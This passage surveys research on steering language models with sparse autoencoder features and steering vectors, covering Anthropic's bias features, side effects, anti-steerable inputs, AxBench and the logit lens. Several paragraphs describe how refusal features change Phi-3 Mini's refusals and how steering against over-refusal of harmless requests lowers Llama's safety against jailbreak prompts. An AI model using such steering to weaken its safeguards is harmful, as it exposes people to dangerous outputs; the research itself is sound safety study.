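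The table gives the changes in percentage points over the range from −5 to 5, with a dash where Anthropic's text has no figure.

| Feature | Change in anti-abortion answers | Change in anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | +50 | +21.6 |
| Left-wing political ideologies | −47 | about −25 |
| Political neutrality | +18 | +24 |
| Discrimination awareness | – | −25 |
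| Immigration | – | +3.9 |

The abortion results for the anti-abortion and left-wing features are the study's best evidence for its feature labels. The changes are large and opposite, and each goes in the direction expected from the feature's label.

The neutrality result is harder to interpret. Anti-abortion answers rose from 32% to 50%, and Anthropic takes 50% to indicate neutrality. But a model that guessed between two options would also score 50%. The MMLU scores make general confusion unlikely at these strengths, though they don't rule out confusion about politics in particular. (Anthropic's list has two political neutrality features, so the two figures in that row may not come from the same one.)

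On BBQ, steering at a factor of 5 with a feature for multiple perspectives and balance reduced the overall bias score by about 3%, the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%. This feature and one for neutrality and impartiality tended to reduce bias in all nine categories. Anthropic considers this promising because the multiple-perspectives feature reduced bias without lowering accuracy on BBQ.

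The neutrality feature may lower bias scores simply by making the model choose "can't tell" more often. That would make the model look less biased in every category, whatever it has learned about fairness. It would also cause errors on questions where the text does settle the answer, and BBQ accuracy did fall slightly with this feature. Anthropic doesn't report how often the steered models chose "can't tell".

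### Results that do not fit

Steering the gender bias awareness feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. Anthropic calls the age result an off-target effect, because the label doesn't mention age and the feature doesn't necessarily fire on texts about age bias.

It is unclear from the post and the appendix whether these BBQ figures are percentage points or relative changes. Percentage points seem likelier, because the bias scores are percentages and the political figures are in points. The appendix plots the scores on a scale from 0% to 40%, so a rise of 10 points would be large. A relative rise of 10% would take a score of 20% only to 22%.

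Steering with the anti-abortion feature raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while steering with the immigration feature raised them by 3.9. Anthropic describes the anti-abortion feature's effect as the largest on this question, although its own figures for the neutrality, discrimination and left-wing features are slightly larger. All four of these features shifted the answers more than five times as much as the immigration feature did, though none has immigration in its label.

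The researchers concluded that there is "no inherent reason" why the contexts that activate a feature should correspond to its effect on the output. This is slightly too strong, because SAE training gives a reason to expect steering to bring up the subject of those contexts, though not a particular opinion about it.

### The right topic and the wrong direction

One feature could fire on both an essay that condemns sexist stereotypes and a post that repeats them, because the two share much of their vocabulary. Someone who reads the activating texts would correctly label the feature "gender bias", but couldn't tell from that label whether turning the feature up makes the model more biased, less biased or just more likely to mention gender.

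The word "awareness" suggests a model that notices and avoids bias, so a reader would probably expect the bias score to fall. Anthropic says its automated labels capture the topic of the activating texts but not necessarily the direction of the effect. It also suggests that the steered model may overemphasise gender, which the benchmark then counts as bias. The nurse example fits this suggestion, because the steered model chose "she" and then commented on the convention of doing so, and a stereotype score would include only the pronoun.

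The same ambiguity might explain the small effect of the immigration feature. The idea that immigrants take jobs appears in writing by people who believe it and by economists who think it is false. If the feature fires on both, steering with it might raise the topic without pushing the model towards either side. The label "Pro-life, anti-abortion", by contrast, specifies a position on abortion.

### Noise, and steering the whole prompt

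The researchers list noise as a limitation and say it is visible in their plots around a factor of 0, but it is probably too small to explain the political results. The percentages in the appendix are all multiples of 0.05, as they would be with 200 questions and 10 samples each. If so, sampling error is at most about 1.1 points per setting and 1.6 points for the difference between two settings. The 21.6 points are far above 1.6, and the 3.9 points are about two and a half times 1.6. A different set of questions could still give different figures.

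A more serious problem is that the researchers steered the whole prompt, including the question. The anti-abortion feature was therefore active while the model processed the immigration question, and may have changed its interpretation of the question as well as its answer. Anthropic suggests steering only the model's response as a cleaner test.

Multiple-choice tests would also miss a feature that changes what a model writes about immigration but not its choice between A and B. The 29 features were chosen by subject from millions, so they can't show how often labels fail in general.

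### Prompts have side effects too

Durmus and colleagues also tried the simplest alternative, which is to tell the model what to think. They wrote five prompts about abortion and five about immigration, from strongly for to strongly against, and measured the answers on both topics. (The captions of two tables in the appendix are swapped, so the figures here follow the column headings.)

| Prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
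|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.05% | 40.85% |
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Mixed feelings about abortion | 46.5% | 34.2% |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0% | 51.45% |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.05% | 48.45% |

None of these prompts mentions immigration, but moving from "generally for" to "generally against" raised anti-immigration answers by 35 points, about half of the 70-point change on abortion. For the anti-abortion feature, the change on immigration was 43% of the change on abortion. Between the two "strongly" prompts, the change on immigration was only 8 points, compared with 55 on abortion, so the comparison between prompting and steering depends on which prompts we choose. Anthropic concludes that prompting and steering had comparably specific effects, but that the experiments are too limited to settle the matter.

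This comparison is useful because the prompt's meaning is clear. If an instruction about abortion changes answers about immigration, the model links the two subjects, perhaps because the people who wrote its training text often held both views. The same link could explain the feature's effect on immigration answers, and the label "anti-abortion" would then still be right.

### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

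In November 2024, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues reported side effects of a different kind in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. They asked it for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, collected the 52 features that fired on at least two tokens of its refusal, and clamped each one while the model answered 250 test prompts. They chose feature 22373 because it raised refusals the most.

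The label "refusal" for this feature comes from steering. O'Brien and colleagues say that a feature "mediates" a behaviour if intervening on it reliably changes the behaviour, and they add that the feature may have other roles. They are claiming only that the feature affects refusal. Further steering can measure how far that claim holds, but it can't confirm it independently, because they also found the feature by steering.

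The table shows refusal rates on Wild Guard, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts, and accuracy on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The clamps are raw activation values, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's factors.

| Clamp | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
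| 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Steering with a refusal feature made the model refuse more safe prompts, as expected. The exam results are harder to explain, because O'Brien and colleagues found no case where the model refused a benchmark question. It gave wrong answers in every group of MMLU subjects, including maths, and chose option C far more often than the others. Running the SAE without steering lowered the MMLU score by only about two points and didn't lower the GSM8K score, so the reconstruction doesn't explain these results.

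The researchers then clamped a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection with safety. The model brought up philosophy in reply to unrelated questions and claimed that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Its benchmark scores could fall even further than with the refusal feature. Steering with a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B also lowered scores. The researchers conclude that the losses probably come from feature steering in general.

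Clamping feature 22373 and a second refusal feature together to only 4 reduced the success rate of one type of automated attack from 54% to 13%, while MMLU fell by three points and GSM8K rose by two. Much of the damage therefore depends on how strongly the features are clamped.

They also tried multiplying the feature's own value by a constant, which leaves the model unchanged wherever that value is zero. MMLU accuracy dropped drastically for multipliers above 500. They take this as a sign that the feature is active on the harmless benchmark questions, but normally too weakly to matter. If so, "refusal" doesn't fully describe what activates the feature, much as the bridge feature activated weakly on texts that weren't about the bridge.

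### Later measurements

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that takes a request such as "be funny", picks several SAE features for it and sets their values. They steered two Llama models towards 14 styles while the models answered 171 MMLU questions, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers. On the 8-billion-parameter model, Auto Steer produced more of the requested style than prompting did, but accuracy was 46%, against 66% with prompting and 64% with no request. On the 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 73% with Auto Steer and 87% with prompting.

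The worst result on the smaller model came from asking Auto Steer for an educational and accessible style, which cut accuracy to 24.7%, about the same as guessing among four options. Asking for that style in the prompt didn't cause a similar drop, so the style itself isn't the cause. But the researchers tested Auto Steer only at its default strength. It also changes several features at once, so the result is evidence about the method, not about any one feature's label. Jørgensen and Hansen, who got better results from SAE steering than earlier benchmarks had, still describe it as "*controlled* damage" to the model.

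Goyal and Daumé (2026) showed in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that a side effect can escape a check that seems sensible. They used steering vectors and related methods, and left out SAE features because earlier work had found them less effective. They tried to stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, and tested for side effects in three ways. The models mostly kept their general abilities. They also still refused most plainly harmful requests, which is the obvious related behaviour to test.

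Then they put jailbreak prompts, texts written to get around a model's refusals, in front of the harmful requests. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the safety score on these prompts was 0.55 without steering and fell by 0.19 to 0.30 with it, depending on the method. They found that jailbreak prompts move a harmful request's activations close to those of harmless requests, so steering the model towards answering harmless requests also affects harmful requests that follow a jailbreak prompt. Anthropic ran only five evaluations on its features and could easily have missed effects like this.

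Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, looked for side effects much more broadly. They built steering vectors for behaviours such as thoroughness and initiative, steered three models at strengths low enough to avoid degenerate text, and had another model score the output on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007.

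A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. Steering tended to make the model either more elaborate or more terse, and scores for explanation depth, initiative and concision changed together. Such a side effect is little evidence of what a particular direction represents. The effects were also often asymmetric between pairs of traits. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

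Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured the side effects of steering 300 SAE features in each of four models. Duan added each feature's decoder direction at a fixed strength and counted how many features in a later layer changed noticeably. In GPT-2 small, features whose decoder directions lay close to many others disturbed more of the later features (rank correlation 0.47), as expected if overlapping directions cause spillover. But the best predictor differed between models, and the predictions were much weaker in Gemma 2 2B. Duan didn't compare the side effects with the features' labels.

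### When a side effect counts against a label

An off-target effect contradicts a label only if the label rules it out, and "anti-abortion" doesn't rule out an effect on immigration answers. The 50-point effect on abortion answers supports the claim that steering the feature changes views on abortion, and the 21.6-point effect on immigration answers doesn't contradict it. The immigration effect does contradict the stronger claim that steering the feature changes views on abortion and nothing else, which would need to be true for anyone who wants precise control over a model.

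The label might still be too narrow. A broader one, "socially conservative opinions", would predict the rise in both the abortion and the immigration answers. Steering the feature on questions about gun control or school prayer would help test this, but only if compared with prompts that state a view on abortion, because those prompts also changed the immigration answers. If steering changed answers on the new topics much more than the prompts did, the broader label would be better.

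The steering results give weaker support to the label of the gender bias awareness feature. Steering with this feature raised the age score at least as much as the gender score, so the two results don't favour "gender" over "social bias" as a label. A feature that only made the model less willing to choose "can't tell" would produce the same results. The texts that activate the feature may still justify the word "gender".

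Steering with either the refusal or the philosophy feature lowered MMLU scores. These features have unrelated labels, so the losses probably come from steering too strongly, and a lower MMLU score is weak evidence that a feature's label is wrong.

The immigration feature has the opposite problem, since it barely changed the model's answers about immigration. Even without the off-target results, we'd have little reason to expect it to control the model's views on the subject. Its label described only the texts on which it fires, and steering never tested that description.

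## Steering that works on some inputs and reverses on others

The scores for Anthropic's 29 bias features are averages over many questions. Steering with the immigration feature raised anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points. That average could come from a small shift on every question, or from large shifts in opposite directions that mostly cancel. The second case would be much worse for anyone relying on the feature.

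Most of the evidence on individual inputs comes from steering vectors, which researchers compute from example prompts without using an SAE.

### How to compute a steering vector

A popular recipe is Contrastive Activation Addition, which Nina Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts with questions that have two possible answers, one that shows the target behaviour and one that doesn't. For honesty, a question might be "Is the sky often blue?", with "Yes" as the honest answer. The researcher appends "Yes" to the question, runs the model and records the residual stream at the answer token in one middle layer. They then do the same with "No" and subtract the second vector from the first. The steering vector is the average of these differences over $N$ questions:

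$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)\right]$$

Here $a(x_i, y_i^+)$ is the vector recorded for question $i$ with the answer that shows the behaviour, and $a(x_i, y_i^-)$ is the vector recorded with the other answer. Both runs contain the same question, so most of what is specific to its subject cancels out. Other differences can remain. For example, if the honest answer were always option A, the vector would partly represent the letter A, so researchers randomise which letter goes with the behaviour.

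They steer the model on a new question by adding $\lambda v$ at the same layer, where $\lambda$ is the steering strength. Steering with an SAE feature is the same operation, with the feature's decoder direction in place of $v$.

### Measuring the effect on each input

Early work on steering vectors mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on each input separately. A language model computes a score called a logit for every possible next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability. They subtracted the logit of the answer that doesn't show the behaviour from the logit of the one that does:

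$$m = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-)$$

A positive $m$ means the model prefers the answer that shows the behaviour. They measured $m$ at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is the steerability. For example, if $m$ is −5, −2 and 2 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 3.5. An input with a negative slope is anti-steerable, meaning steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

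A simpler measure is how much $m$ changes when the strength goes from 0 to 1. Suppose we steer a model towards honesty on five questions (the numbers are made up):

| Question | $m$ without steering | $m$ with steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | 2.0 | +4.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | +3.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

The vector seems to work on average, with a mean change of +1.2, but the change went the wrong way on two of the five questions, including question 5, where the model switched to the dishonest answer. The model prefers the honest answer on four questions both before and after steering. Reporting only question 1 would make the vector look excellent.

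### Forty behaviours in two models

Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, which are small models by current standards. Most of the datasets came from a collection of questions that a language model had written to probe other models' behaviour and personality, with 1,000 questions per trait. For each dataset, they computed a steering vector from 40% of the questions, used 10% to choose a layer, and tested the vector on the remaining 50%.

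In every dataset, steerability varied widely and was negative for some inputs. On questions about whether the model would accept a neutral change to its goals, most inputs clustered around a high value. On questions about preferring immediate rewards, the inputs formed two clusters. In some datasets with two clusters, one cluster was negative. Several datasets had almost as many inputs with negative steerability as with positive.

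Tan and colleagues traced part of this variation to the answer format. Steering had a larger effect when the matching answer was option B on questions about goal changes, and when it was option A on questions about whether the model is aware of being a language model. Vectors also tended to work better when the matching answer was "Yes". The letter changes how far steering moves the model, which is separate from any existing preference for answering "A", because $m$ already includes that preference before steering. This bias appeared even though the researchers had balanced the letters when they computed the vectors. It explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained.

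Some behaviours hardly responded to steering. The researchers suggest that the data may have been poor, that the model may not represent the behaviour as a direction, or that it may represent what we call one behaviour as several separate ones. The last possibility would also explain the datasets with two clusters.

They then tested the vectors on new prompts that either encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, with the instruction in the system message or before the question. A vector that worked well on the original prompts usually worked on the new ones too (rank correlation 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but on average less well, especially in Qwen. Vectors also transferred somewhat worse between settings where the unsteered model behaved differently. This is a practical problem because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't already do.

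Datasets that were steerable in one model tended to be steerable in the other (rank correlation 0.77). The two models differ in size, architecture and training data, so the reversals probably depend more on the behaviour and the questions than on the particular model.

### Why some vectors reverse more often

One possible fix is to compute the vectors from better prompts. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven types of training prompt on 36 of these datasets, again with Llama 2. Each type included the answer token, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or some combination of these.

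All seven types of vector moved the model in the intended direction on average, but 29% to 43% of the test questions moved the wrong way, depending on the type. This share varied much more with the behaviour than with the prompt type, and ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Braun and colleagues count a question as anti-steerable if $m$ falls at a strength of 1, whereas Tan and colleagues use the slope over seven strengths, so the shares in the two papers aren't exactly comparable.

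Vectors for the same behaviour, computed from different prompt types, had pairwise cosine similarities from 0.07 (almost perpendicular) to 0.86, yet they performed about equally well. Successful steering therefore doesn't identify one direction as the model's representation of honesty, because quite different directions would have passed the same test.

Steering had larger effects and reversed on fewer inputs in datasets where the individual training differences agreed more with each other. Suppose two questions give the differences (3, 4) and (3, −4). Their average, the steering vector, is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. If both differences were (3, 0), the similarity would be 1. In the six most steerable datasets, the differences mostly pointed the same way as the vector, while in the six least steerable they were scattered, and some were perpendicular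 to it.

Braun and colleagues found a second predictor by measuring where the recorded activations lie along the steering direction. The activations for the two kinds of answer formed distinct groups for steerable behaviours but overlapped for the others. When the groups overlap, the vector connects the averages of two groups that are hard to tell apart along that direction, so the mixed effects of steering are less surprising.

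Noisy vectors don't explain the reversals well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same model and datasets, compared vectors computed from random subsets of 500 questions with the vector computed from all 500. For most datasets, 150 questions were enough for a cosine similarity above 0.95, though the overlap in questions raises the similarity a little. The vectors in the main experiments used 250 questions, so they were mostly stable, and more data would probably not have removed the reversals.

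Braun also gives an example in which the two groups overlap along the steering vector, but a linear classifier separates them quite well. The model may therefore represent a behaviour clearly even if adding the average difference between the groups doesn't control it. Braun concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlations across 36 datasets in a single model. The thesis also shares its data with the paper, so it isn't an independent replication.

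### What carries over to SAE features

A researcher builds a steering vector from examples of a behaviour chosen in advance, so bad examples produce a bad vector, whereas an SAE feature exists before it has a label. The 29% to 43% range therefore doesn't estimate how often SAE features reverse. The agreement between training differences can't be used as a predictor for SAE features either, because they have no pairs of example answers behind them.

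The intervention is the same, however, and in both cases its effects on later layers depend on the rest of the prompt. So it makes sense to check, for an SAE feature, how many inputs moved the wrong way and whether the result holds when options A and B are swapped. The political tests of Anthropic's features used multiple-choice questions, so a bias towards certain answer positions could have affected them too.

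When an output can only move one of two ways, such as an error rate that rises or falls or an answer that switches between A and B, one successful prompt is weak evidence that a steering direction works. Suppose a useless direction moves the output the right way on half of all inputs, and a good one does so on 97%, as on the best of Braun and colleagues' datasets. One success then raises the odds that the direction is good rather than useless by a factor of only 1.94 (0.97 / 0.5), while ten successes on ten independent questions raise them by a factor of about 750. Golden Gate Claude's replies are stronger evidence than a single two-way result, because a useless direction would hardly ever make a model bring up a particular bridge.

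### One SAE feature in many contexts

Hoang and colleagues obtained direct evidence on SAE features by removing value-like and pointer-like features. For each context, they recorded how removing a feature changed the logit of every token in the vocabulary, then compared these changes across contexts by cosine similarity. If removing the feature always raises and lowers the same tokens in the same proportions, the average similarity is close to 1. An average near 0 can mean that the effects are unrelated or that some are opposites, so they then tested for several other patterns.

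Hoang and colleagues used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and three SAEs with about 65,000 features each. The pointer-like features were active on at least 90% of the prompts in a task, such as repeating a sequence of random words or applying a made-up rule like "Every storpist is a stopin". A search had picked out the value-like features because swapping them between prompts changes which country the model assigns to a city. Hoang and colleagues analysed at most 64 contexts per feature and left out features with fewer than eight. The table shows how many features fit each pattern, with the three SAE designs in the last three columns. It counts a pointer-like feature once for every task in which it was selected.

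| Pattern of effects | Pointer-like, all SAEs | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| One line, but opposite directions | 0 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Several distinct directions | 0 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Spread over a few dimensions | 3 | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| No pattern identified | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
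| Total | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

Features whose effects lie on one line but point in opposite directions are the closest counterpart to the anti-steerable inputs above. They are even rarer than consistent features, with only 14 among more than 10,000 value-like features. When a feature's effect varies, it usually seems to scatter. The numbers depend on the thresholds for each pattern, and the researchers warn against drawing conclusions about the many features in which they identified no pattern.

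Scatter is easy to understand for a feature that helps the model copy. Removing the feature should lower the logit of "apple" when the word to copy is "apple", and the logit of "car" when the word is "car". Hoang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for factual features. Removing a feature for France might make "Japan" more likely in one sentence and "Spanish" more likely in another.

These experiments removed features at their natural strength. Clamping a feature at several times its maximum may well have a more uniform effect, because a strong enough clamp can override the prompt. That would explain why the bridge feature produced such similar replies to unrelated questions, while most features behave so differently from one context to the next. Some of the consistency in clamping demonstrations would then come from the strength of the clamp, and would be weak evidence of what the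 feature does on ordinary text.

### Predicting which features steer consistently

Duan's study of side effects also measured how consistent steering was across passages. Duan steered only the last token of each passage, using some passages where the feature fired strongly and others where it fired weakly or not at all. The stability score is the average cosine similarity between the logit changes in each passage and the mean change over all passages. The main form of the score ignores the sign, so effects that point in opposite directions still count as stable.

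As with side effects, Duan tried to predict stability from statistics that take little compute and no steering. These included the closeness of decoder directions, how often the feature fires together with others, and how strongly its direction affects the logits if we skip the later layers. On features left out of the fitting, the rank correlation between the predictions and a sign-sensitive version of the stability score was 0.55 in GPT-2 small, 0.59 in Pythia-70M, 0.40 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.45 in Llama 3.1 8B. Predictions from firing frequency alone were much worse.

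Duan then used the predictions to choose features. One group of 25 to 32 features per model had the best predicted combination of high stability and few side effects, and another group had the worst. Duan steered with both groups on new passages.

| Model | Stability, best predicted | Stability, worst predicted | Side effects, best predicted | Side effects, worst predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
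| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

The side-effect columns show the number of disturbed later features divided by the size of the change in the logits. The method picked out more stable features in the two tiny models. In Gemma and Llama, the features it picked had fewer side effects but were not more stable. In Gemma, the group that was supposed to be more stable scored slightly lower, though the difference could be chance.

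The scores differ much more between models than between groups. In Gemma and Llama, even the best-predicted features scored about 0.2. If a feature's effects in 256 contexts were equal in size but had nothing in common, the score would be about 0.06, so the effects have a little in common. Part of the difference between models may come from the steering strength. Duan used a strength of 1 in every model, which can be a strong intervention in one model and a weak one in another. In GPT-2 small, where Duan also tried strengths of 0.5 and 2, the better-predicted group was more stable at all three strengths.

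Duan didn't compare stability with labels either, so we don't know whether features with good labels steer more consistently. That comparison would be easy to run and would help show whether steering can check a label. If well-labelled features were no more stable than badly labelled ones, a consistent steering effect would be weak evidence that a label is good.

### Does a varying effect count against a label?

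The effect claim for a feature labeled "honesty" is that raising it makes the output more honest. If raising it makes the output less honest on a third of the questions, the claim is false for those questions. Tan and colleagues similarly conclude that in many cases their steering vectors may not correspond to the intended concept, and that steering may work only where incidental properties of the prompt help it.

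Some concepts should have different effects in different contexts. Raising a feature labeled "disagreement with the user" should push the model towards "No" if the user says "Paris is in Italy, right?", and towards "Yes, it is" if the user says "Paris isn't in France, right?". The effect on the logit of "No" would reverse, although the model disagrees more in both cases. A feature for copying is a more extreme example, since the label would be wrong if the feature promoted the same word in every prompt.

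Whether a change in effect across inputs counts against the effect claim depends on what we measure. Tan and colleagues' score adapts to the input, because $y^+$ is whichever answer shows the behaviour on that question. A reversal on this score therefore counts against the effect claim and can't be attributed to context-sensitivity, unless the language model that wrote the questions marked the wrong answer. Hoang and colleagues, like Duan, compare raw changes over the whole vocabulary. Low similarity on that measure doesn't contradict the label "France", because the label doesn't imply that the same tokens would change in every sentence.

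One of Hoang and colleagues' experiments comes closer to a test that adapts to the context. They removed all the features selected for a task at once and checked whether the model still gave the right answer for each prompt. On a task where the prompt assigns labels to random words, removing nine features from the TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features that were about as active left it at 93.6% on average. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy more than removing such controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, though in one of them accuracy fell by only 4.3 points. The sets have a consistent effect when measured against the right answer in each context, even though the individual features' effects on the logits look diffuse. However, the sets contain up to 78 features, so we can't infer from this experiment what any single feature means.

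Almost any reversal can be explained after the fact by claiming that the feature represents a subtle, context-sensitive concept. A varying effect should therefore count as evidence for a label only if the label predicts the variation in advance, as "copying" does when it is used to predict which word will become less likely in each prompt. Correctly predicting such a pattern supports a label more strongly than correctly predicting more mentions of a topic, because few rival labels would predict the same pattern.

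Tan and colleagues found that in some datasets, whether the matching answer was option A or B strongly predicted how well steering would work. This variation is predictable, but it still counts against the label, because at least part of the vector's effect is related to the form of the question rather than the behaviour it is named after.

A split between two clusters of inputs is more ambiguous. If steering towards "prefers immediate rewards" works on one group of questions and reverses on another, the groups may differ in a way the researcher hasn't noticed, such as whether the reward goes to the model or to a user. The direction could then have a clear meaning that the label describes badly. To find out, we would have to read the questions in each cluster, write a new label that explains the split, and test it on new questions. Neither Duan nor Hoang and colleagues did this for individual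 SAE features. Their results show that effects vary with context, but not how much of that variation a good label would have predicted.

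## Features that detect a concept and features that produce it

In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, Wu and colleagues steered Gemma 2 with about 2,000 labeled SAE features and had a judge model rate whether the concept in each label appeared in the replies. Steering with the features scored far below simply instructing the model to mention the concept.

Arad and colleagues replied that many of these features were the wrong kind for steering. In their account, some features mainly detect a pattern in the input, others mainly make certain words more likely in the output, and few do both. If so, activating texts and steering experiments often show different properties of a feature, and an accurate label based on those texts doesn't guarantee that steering will work, or the reverse.

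### What AxBench measured

Wu and colleagues used two sizes of Gemma 2 and two layers of each. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from a public list of SAE feature labels. They gave the steered model 10 instructions per concept, and the judge rated each reply from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it contains the concept, whether it relates to the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

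$$\text{overall} = \frac{3}{1/\text{concept} + 1/\text{instruct} + 1/\text{fluency}}$$

The overall score is zero if any of the three is zero. The best of 14 steering strengths was chosen using five of the instructions, and the result comes from the other five.

The overall score measures how useful a steering method is, not how well a label predicts an effect. Jørgensen and Hansen, who reused the benchmark in 2026, steered with a feature labeled "China" and asked the model for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. It recommended the Forbidden City and the Great Wall. The reply got 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0, even though the label predicted the effect very well.

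Wu and colleagues also tested detection. A language model wrote passages with and without each concept, including hard ones without it that use a related word in a different sense. The detection score in the table is the AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection score |
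|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (a light form of fine-tuning) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 |

To steer by prompt, the researchers had a language model write an instruction to bring up the concept, then put it in front of the request. Prompting beat every other method on average, and its lead was larger on the 9-billion-parameter model, where it scored 1.07.

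The detection score of 0.695 suggests that many of the labels were also poor descriptions of the features' activations. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that this explains at least some of the SAEs' poor results.

The last row of the table replaces the labeled feature with the one whose activations best separate passages with the concept from those without it. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve. A feature can detect a concept well, and so have a nearly correct activation claim, without being any better at producing the concept than a feature that detects it less well.

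### The logit lens

To tell the two kinds of feature apart, Arad and colleagues used the logit lens to guess quickly which words a feature promotes. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this technique in 2020.

A language model turns its final residual stream vector into a prediction by normalising it and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits. The logit lens applies this last step to a vector from earlier in the model, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. For an SAE feature, the vector is its decoder direction $d_i$:

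$$\ell(d_i) = W_{\text{unembed}}^{\top}\,\text{LN}(d_i)$$

LN is the normalisation, which this toy example ignores. Suppose a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the columns for three tokens are (1, 1, 0) for "bridge", (1, 0, 0) for "river" and (0, 0, 1) for "fog". The feature's logits are then 1.4 for "bridge", 0.6 for "river" and 0 for "fog". Arad and colleagues keep the 20 tokens with the highest logits and treat this list as a faithful explanation of the feature's role.

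Computing the list takes one matrix multiplication per feature and requires no text. The list is only a guess about the feature's effect, because later layers in the real model also respond to the direction and may transform it.

### The input score and the output score

The input score measures whether a feature fires on the words in its own list. Arad and colleagues collected between 20 and 100 texts that activate the feature strongly and noted the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is the collection of these tokens and $\ell$ is the list, then

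$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For example, a feature whose strongest token is on the list in 37 of 45 texts scores 0.822.

The output score measures whether steering with the feature produces the words in the list. They gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature by 10 times the largest activation on the prompt. Then they took the token from the list that ranked highest in the model's prediction, with rank $r$ and probability $p$, and compared the steered run with the unsteered one:

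$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

$|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, about 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2. The rank hardly matters in practice, because a token with a probability of 1% can have at most 99 tokens ranked above it, which makes the bracket at least 0.9996. The listed words also have almost no probability after a neutral prompt, so the output score is roughly the probability of the most likely listed word under strong steering.

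### "Primary" and "hair"

Two features from Gemma 2 2B show the contrast. Their lists of top tokens look equally clear. The top five are all versions of "primary" for a feature in layer 8 and all versions of "hair" for a feature in layer 22.

| | "Primary" feature | "Hair" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 8 | 22 |
| Input score | 0.822 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.808 |
| Steered continuation of "She saw a" | a teacher who was responsible for teaching her son | a girl with messy hair |
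| Continuation at high strength | "school" over and over | "hair" over and over |

The "primary" feature fires on the word "primary", but steering with it doesn't make the model write that word. Arad and colleagues count the teacher sentence as showing no steering effect. They suggest that the model repeats "school" because it continues as if the previous word had been "primary".

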